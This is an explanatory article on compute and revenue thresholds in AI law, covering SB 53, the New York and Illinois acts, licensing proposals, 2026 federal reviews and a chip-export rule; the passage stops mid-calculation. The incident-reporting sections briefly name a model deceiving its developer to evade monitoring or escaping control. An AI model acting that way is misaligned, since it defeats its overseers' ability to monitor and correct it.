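# Scale thresholds for licensing and reporting frontier AI training in state and national law

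## Training runs, computing power and regulatory thresholds

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply only to developers working above a certain scale, which most of these laws measure by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and the European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Developers above the threshold have duties that smaller competitors do not, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The US state laws do not require developers to obtain a licence before they begin.

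### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers automatically. The model processes an example, and an algorithm calculates how far the output was from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples.

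The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into stages. Pre-training comes first and gives the model broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by training it further on a narrower dataset or by rewarding good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

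Running the finished model also takes computing power, though very little each time. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite figures for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, of about 3 x 10^23 operations to train and about 3 x 10^11 for a single use. The model would have to run a trillion times before its use took as many operations as its training. Systems with hundreds of millions of users do reach that point, and the operations spent on using popular systems can exceed the training total many times over. The total counted under SB 53 leaves out everyday use. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the rewarding of good answers) or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide to the statute, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*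 (2025).

### A FLOP is a unit of work

These laws measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part, such as 3.5 x 7.1, the example given in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI (Federal Register, 2023), formally defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as a whole number scaled by an exponent, so 12.345 becomes 12345 x 10^-3. The order and SB 53 also count operations on whole numbers, while the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations.

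Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. It is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the two to the distance a car has travelled and its speed, since you can't work out how far a car has gone just from how fast it can go. The abbreviations add to the confusion, because "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS", with a capital S, conventionally means operations per second.

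Some policy papers confuse total operations with operations per second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says compute thresholds are often measured in operations per second, then lists 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, which are totals. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same wrong unit. If the thresholds were speeds, the laws would have no effect. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of recent years, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would require about 100 billion of them.

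Executive Order 14110 set separate reporting thresholds for the total operations used to train a model and the speed of a computing cluster. A company had to report on a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The owner of a cluster had to report it if its theoretical maximum speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second, even if the cluster sat idle. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

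### From chips and days to 10^26

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the basic formula for converting hardware into a total:

operations = chips x peak speed x share of peak achieved x seconds

The manufacturer's data sheet gives the chip's peak speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Halving the precision from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak speed.

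A cluster of 25,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, performs 25,000 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a training run reaches the 10^26 threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. That is near the upper end of the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading systems.

The terms multiply, so changing any one of them changes the training time. At 20% of peak the same chips need about 231 days, and at 60% about 77. Four times as many chips, at the original 40%, need 29 days. In principle a developer could cross the threshold with a small cluster by training for longer, but Erben and colleagues think training runs are unlikely to last more than a year. On that assumption, reaching 10^26 takes at least about 8,000 chips of this kind, or fewer if the chips are faster.

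Most people in this debate use the research organisation Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around 2 x 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. By mid-2026 the largest known training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 x 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

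Data centres have grown too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs each month. Twenty runs take about 4 x 10^26 operations, so the site could pass California's threshold in about a week. Lee expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in the world.

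As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch's list had three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures contradict a claim in Brookings' otherwise useful guide, *What is California's AI safety law?*, that no current model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The list is probably an undercount, because *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training totals. Outsiders have to estimate them, and a recent model with no estimate may well be above the threshold.

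### What to measure, and what follows

After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic and policy leaders how the state should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result. Its chapter on thresholds defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds that value to more scrutiny. A legislature writing such a rule makes two separate choices, which public debate often confuses.

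A legislature setting a threshold has to choose which quantity to measure. Training compute is the most common choice in AI law, but a legislature could use the money a training run costs, the developer's revenue, or the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues sort the options into four groups, by whether they describe the developer, the cost of development, the model itself, or its impact on the world. Other fields of law have examples of each kind. US labour law exempts some businesses with revenue under $500,000 a year from record-keeping. Limits on lead in children's products depend on a laboratory test of the product. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is a measure of impact. A law can also combine quantities. SB 53 uses training compute, but reserves its heavier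 duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Lawmakers also choose what happens above a threshold, and the same threshold can trigger very different rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, includes one by Al Ramiah and colleagues that would ban training above 10^25 outright. Two others, which the survey lists under the names Miotti and Aguirre, would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25 and impose a ban only at 10^27. A law that requires companies to file a form above a low threshold may therefore burden them far less than one that lets regulators refuse permission above a high threshold.

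### Why the law draws a line at all

In the example above, a run that stops after 115 days falls just below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while one that continues to day 117 exceeds it, yet the two models would be almost impossible to tell apart by using them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold sets a discrete boundary. The law still needs a boundary to determine whether a company has to file a safety report.

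The California report bases its case for thresholds on proportionality, the idea that obligations should match the risk and the developer's ability to bear them. A threshold spares small organisations and lets a regulator concentrate on the few cases that warrant attention. Without one, a legislature could impose the duty on everybody, but a university laboratory would then carry the same paperwork as a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. It could also let officials judge each developer case by case, but that would be slow, and developers would not know in advance whether the duty applied to them. The drawback of a threshold is that it has to be based on something measurable, which may not correspond closely to the risk the law is meant to address.

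The point at which a threshold quantity can be measured also matters. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and often does so anyway to set a budget. Test results require a model to test, and users can't be counted before release. A duty about how to conduct the training run therefore cannot depend on the number of users, because the run would be over before the developer learned that the duty applied.

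Bommasani and colleagues add that a usable quantity needs an agreed method of measurement, and that outsiders should be able to check the result. They warn that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as they did under an earlier AI rule in New York. Training compute meets these requirements fairly well, although checking it may require access to records of what a developer's chips were doing. The California report still advises against using compute alone. If laws use it at all, the report recommends it as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look. It also recommends letting officials change the quantity being measured as well as the threshold number. That seems a sensible minimum, because the compute used in the largest known training runs grows fivefold in a year.

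### From calls for licensing to the state laws

Some AI companies supported the idea of a compute threshold early on. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and a few days later Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option available. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year. The first compute threshold to take effect, in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, required only reporting. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. That summer California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was much more demanding than any bill that has since become state law, and Newsom vetoed it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records,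 but states continued to legislate. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Also in 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced models, which sets up voluntary federal oversight without formal licensing.

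## How a licence differs from registration, reporting and disclosure

A law with a scale threshold can impose any of four duties on developers above the threshold. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information, such as a safety framework. A reporting duty requires it to give information to an authority, as Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. A registration duty requires it to file for entry on an official list, and the authority can't refuse anyone who files correctly. A licence is permission that a developer must get before starting an activity, and the authority can refuse or revoke it.

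A licence differs from the other duties in that the authority can refuse permission before training or release begins. A motor vehicle office will register a car for anyone whose papers and fee are in order, but it can refuse the same person a driving licence if they fail the test. A developer that publishes a thin safety framework under a disclosure law may face a fine or bad press, but it can still go ahead with its training run. Under a licensing law, the run would have to wait until the regulator approved it.

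A licence covers a particular activity, so a law can require one for releasing or exporting a model but not for training it. If the authority doesn't respond, an applicant for a licence has to keep waiting. If the authority only has a power to block, the developer can go ahead unless officials notice the danger and act in time. The government can refuse under either rule, but a blocking power is much less of a burden on developers and more of one on officials.

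No US state requires a licence to train an AI model. California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure and reporting, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes all three measures as transparency bills. Politicians and campaigners have proposed licences, but none of the proposals below has become law.

### Licensing proposals in Congress and the states

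In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a US AI act. It called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework remained an outline and set no numerical size threshold. It also mixed registration with licensing, since companies would "register" with the body but their licences would depend on maintaining risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. It was a licensing proposal, because a body that can attach such conditions to a licence can also refuse one.

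The same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their proposal two years earlier had included a licence but no size threshold, whereas this bill would cover developers using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. The penalty for deploying a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day. The requirement is less than a full licence, because a developer that cooperates fully could still release a model that does badly in the tests. Congress has not enacted the bill.

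The New York State Legislature's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* would require "registration and licensing" of high-risk advanced AI systems, set up an ethical code of conduct, and prohibit some systems altogether. Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced the first version in October 2023 (New York State Assembly, 2023). The bill bases licensing on risk, not size. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act (A8195) including licensing requirements*, a developer would have to disclose a system's existence and function by applying for a licence when it actively deploys the system, and when it later upgrades the system or expands its intended uses. A company could therefore complete a training run of any size before it had to apply. The bill would license the operation of AI systems and restrict training only through its list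 of prohibited systems.

The 2023 version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Vanel and two colleagues reintroduced it in January 2025 as *New York Assembly Bill A03356*. Legilist's *A 3356* lists it as still before the Assembly's science and technology committee, with no action since January 2026.

In December 2025, a Californian named Alexander Oldham filed a ballot initiative to regulate "certain large" AI companies, as its official title put it. He withdrew it on February 26, 2026, three weeks after the state had cleared it for signature gathering. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a proposed commission of seven appointed members that could register, audit and fine AI companies and issue "capability licenses". Each company would write a plan covering displaced workers, human monitoring of its systems and the means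 to shut them down. According to the state's official summary, companies would notify the commission before expanding what their systems could do, and the commission could limit the expansion if the plan was inadequate. That is closer to a power to block than to a licence. Under either description, the commission could block or limit an increase in a system's capabilities before it happened. Since developers usually add capabilities by further training, this power would probably have reached training runs.

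### Anthropic's proposals and Amodei's plan

By mid-2026 some of the most detailed proposals for government control were coming from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published plans eight days apart, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main difference between them. Under Anthropic's plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment.

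Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mostly pushed for transparency laws, but in June he wrote that such measures were not enough and pointed to the cyberattack abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* nevertheless warns against giving regulators overly broad power.

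A draft bill that Anthropic wrote for Congress, which leaked in October, would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for an order and show that the risk was imminent (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Unlike a licence, the bill would not require developers to get permission, and the government would have to win in court before the release date.

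On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems building their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations they license would carry it out. The most far-reaching part is "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as quoted in an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

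By this test, Amodei's plan only partly resembles a licence. The government could block a training run, which neither Anthropic's leaked draft nor any state law allows. But Amodei describes a power to block, not a requirement to get approval, and a developer below the capability thresholds would need no approval. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would end without anyone's permission. If every model above a threshold had to pass a government test before training could continue, the plan would in effect be a licence. Whether it does so depends on drafting that Amodei has not yet done.

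Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness. The essay rejects a general pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider his position too weak and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Unlike a licensing requirement, a ban gives nobody the option of applying for an exception.

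### Federal review in 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is harder to classify, though its text creates no licence. Under the order, which President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorising any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

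Events over the next five weeks looked different, as Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it held back and launched the model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but they did not publish it.

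Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it, because after June 12 every developer knew what might follow a refusal. People with very different politics agree that this is a form of licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it worse than formal licensing, because a company has no clear procedure to follow and no decision to contest. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a Transformer article sympathetic to regulation, describes it as an arbitrary form of licensing that operates after the fact.

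*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without any threat. The government helps choose which partners get early access, so taking part has commercial value. The test is classified, so a developer must ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. The newsletter also says the framework could instead become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to use it.

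Just Security notes that mandatory licensing would require a statute, so the president could not have created it by order alone, and courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to do so. The administration got its result with Anthropic by using export controls, a separate, existing power.

The facts support part of Conner's claim. The government said no to Anthropic after release and to OpenAI before general release. A developer planning a major launch today would take a considerable risk by not asking first. Yet no published rule requires it to ask, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Two cases within a month are also weak evidence of a settled system. By October the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Both cases concerned access to finished models. The government did not stop a training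 run, and the size of the run was not part of the order's criterion.

### The chip-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department runs one licensing scheme with a scale threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could use the same chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

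According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 the rule has required a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, counted across linked data centres so that an operator can't split the work between sites to stay under the threshold. The licence requirement also applies to a later change of use, even if the first buyer had no such customer. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to obtain a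 licence. The rule also extends chip licensing to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and repeals most of a January 2025 rule, never enforced, that would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. For Nvidia's H100 this is about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

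A frontier training run needs far more than that. At 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the assumption used earlier, 750 chips perform

750 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 3 x 10^17 operations per second

and to reach 10^26 operations they need

10^26 / (3 x 10^17) = 3.3 x 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years.

Even at full peak speed, they would need more than four years. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over a year. A company that wanted to reach 10^26 within a year would need about ten times the chips that trigger the rule.

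The rule counts as a licence because officials can refuse permission before the chips are shipped. Whether it applies depends on the customer. An American company can train a model of any size for itself without applying under the rule, while a Chinese company's supplier needs permission at a level of computing power well below the frontier. Legislators who want to license domestic training can learn from the rule that the government can base a licence on a quantity of computing power, but they can learn little from it about whether they should.

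### The argument for licensing, and the objections

Supporters of licensing assume that an AI model can do harm before its release, that penalties imposed afterward come too late, and that a regulator can judge in advance which models are dangerous.

There is good support for the idea that harm can come before release. Anthropic's policy paper describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including governments, and thieves can take a model from a developer's servers whether or not it is on sale. Companies also use new models internally, sometimes to help build the next ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If those employees are right, a law that applies only from release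 applies too late. But the risk of harm before release supports any rule that applies inside the company, not just licensing. A statute could require strong security and resident evaluators during training without requiring the developer to get permission to start.

The claim that penalties come too late is also plausible, because a fine does not undo a disaster, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has let the public download them. Opponents reply that the prospect of lawsuits already makes companies careful. Amodei would keep liability but says it cannot ensure safety alone. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees, because the incentives of companies and the public do not line up. This supports letting the government act early, but it doesn't settle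 whether every developer above a threshold should have to wait for approval, since a power to block dangerous models would also let the government act before harm occurs. Conner favours a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts, over the present arrangement.

The third premise is the weakest. The comparison with the FAA assumes that someone knows which tests a safe model would pass. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, including the threshold definitions and the institutions to do the assessing.

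*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could in practice run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing schemes. It warns that any of the four may fail because the necessary technical methods or capable agencies are missing. Licensing is the most exposed to this risk, because an official has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough before granting or refusing a licence. An official can run a register with a list and a filing deadline, and can at least partly enforce a disclosure duty by checking that a document exists.

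The difficulty is greater for a licence to train, because there is no model to test when the developer applies. The regulator can look at the size of the planned run, the developer's security and its record with earlier models, and can set conditions for stopping partway. These checks are reasonable, but they provide more evidence about the developer than about the model. When licensing a release, the regulator can at least use test results. Advocates of licensing training would do better to defend it as a check on security and preparation than as a prediction of what the model will be able to do.

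The best-known objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be too high for the many small custom models inside businesses. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $500 million pays 2% of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $10 million pays all of it.

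The standard answer to this objection is a scale threshold, and the one in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all the models Sacks describes. The objection is stronger for a well-funded newcomer, which would cross the $1 billion research-spending threshold before it had any revenue. Neely adds that a company writing its own rules tends to set requirements it can meet, and no threshold removes that version of the objection. Exempting small models also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note.

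Sacks has also objected to the delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that in August he called an earlier plan for testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that China would win while American models waited. He said the aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. In the one recent example of federal clearance, GPT-5.6 waited only 12 days between its limited preview and the reported approval, but that was a single model and an improvised process, and a queue of applications could take longer. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, still describes the restrictions as a threat to American innovation and a help to Chinese rivals, and OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

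Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. Amodei thinks export controls on chips can protect the lead in the meantime, so the case for waiting depends partly on rules like the one of November 2026.

Finally, licensing raises constitutional doubts. American courts are very suspicious of any law that makes people get official permission before they publish, and a company could argue that releasing a model, or at least its code, is a form of publishing. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case about export licences for encryption software, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The James Madison Institute argues that, in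 practice, officials who can block a company's revenue can ask for concessions unrelated to safety, including changes to what a model is allowed to say. Conner worries that officials could make such demands in secret during the present federal reviews. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though a court might still object to the licence itself. A duty to publish a safety framework raises a milder free-speech question, because it compels a company to speak but leaves it free to release the model.

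## Which developers the California, New York and Illinois laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two-step test to decide which developers their laws cover. The first step is whether a developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The second is whether it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold has a few duties, and the laws set almost no penalties for neglecting them. A developer that exceeds both must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

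The wording comes from California's SB 53, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted most of it in *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026. Illinois did the same in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

### Step one: more than 10^26 operations

All three laws define a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather would probably fall outside this definition, however much computing went into training it. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. The laws apply the threshold to each model separately, so a company that trains ten models with 2 x 10^25 operations each has no frontier model, although its total is twice the threshold.

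In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, if it "intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold. The cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier needs about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, so if its owner plans a 120-day run, both laws cover the owner from the first day. Illinois left out the words about intention, so a developer there can more easily argue that coverage starts only when the run crosses the threshold.

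All three laws place three main duties on frontier developers of any size. One is to publish a transparency report when releasing a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. A smaller developer's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most companies already publish nearly all of this, and a model card (the technical summary that usually accompanies a release) is enough if it contains the same information.

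The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

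The third duty is to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that clause would not require a developer to report a foreign government's theft of a leading model's weights if no one was hurt.

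California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks. No frontier developer may punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. New York's rewritten article has no equivalent section.

### Step two: more than $500 million in revenue

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million. This includes revenue from outside AI and the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A retail group therefore could not avoid the revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer.

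Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, the heavier duties can take effect well after a company starts growing. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would become a large developer on January 1, 2028, regardless of what it had released before then.

The main additional duty is the safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. None of the laws specifies how much risk is acceptable, so each developer sets its own thresholds and is legally bound by them.

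In its transparency reports, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another agreed or declared schedule, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. This duty can apply to a model that the company never releases.

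The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and supervision:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
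| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

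From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to register, in the sense used earlier, but not to get a licence. A developer will need an up-to-date disclosure statement on file before it can train, release or run a frontier model in either state. The statement names the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people. The company must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Neither law lets officials reject a complete and accurate statement, and both require them to publish a list of the companies that have filed. California's law has no registration duty.

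### What the Illinois audit checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) observe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

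The audit tests whether the company has complied with the law's transparency section, which includes following its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose framework requires very little. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, and this assessment may prove more useful. Without an audit, the state and the public have to take the company's word that it follows its framework.

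### Penalties apply almost entirely to large developers

The civil penalties in all three laws apply to a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. A California employee who suffers retaliation can sue the smaller developer and recover legal fees. Otherwise, its compliance depends mostly on goodwill, reputation and whatever other laws might apply.

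The penalties are small even for large developers. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The total could be higher if a company committed several violations at once, and a public lawsuit would probably worry it more than the penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no right to do so.

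### How revenue replaced training cost

California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on market prices for computing. It would also have covered models made by using at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. The duties were heavier too. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger.

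The two parts of that test would have drifted apart over time. On the earlier assumptions, 25,000 chips running for 10^7 seconds (about 2,778 hours) reach 10^26 operations, which makes about 69 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs

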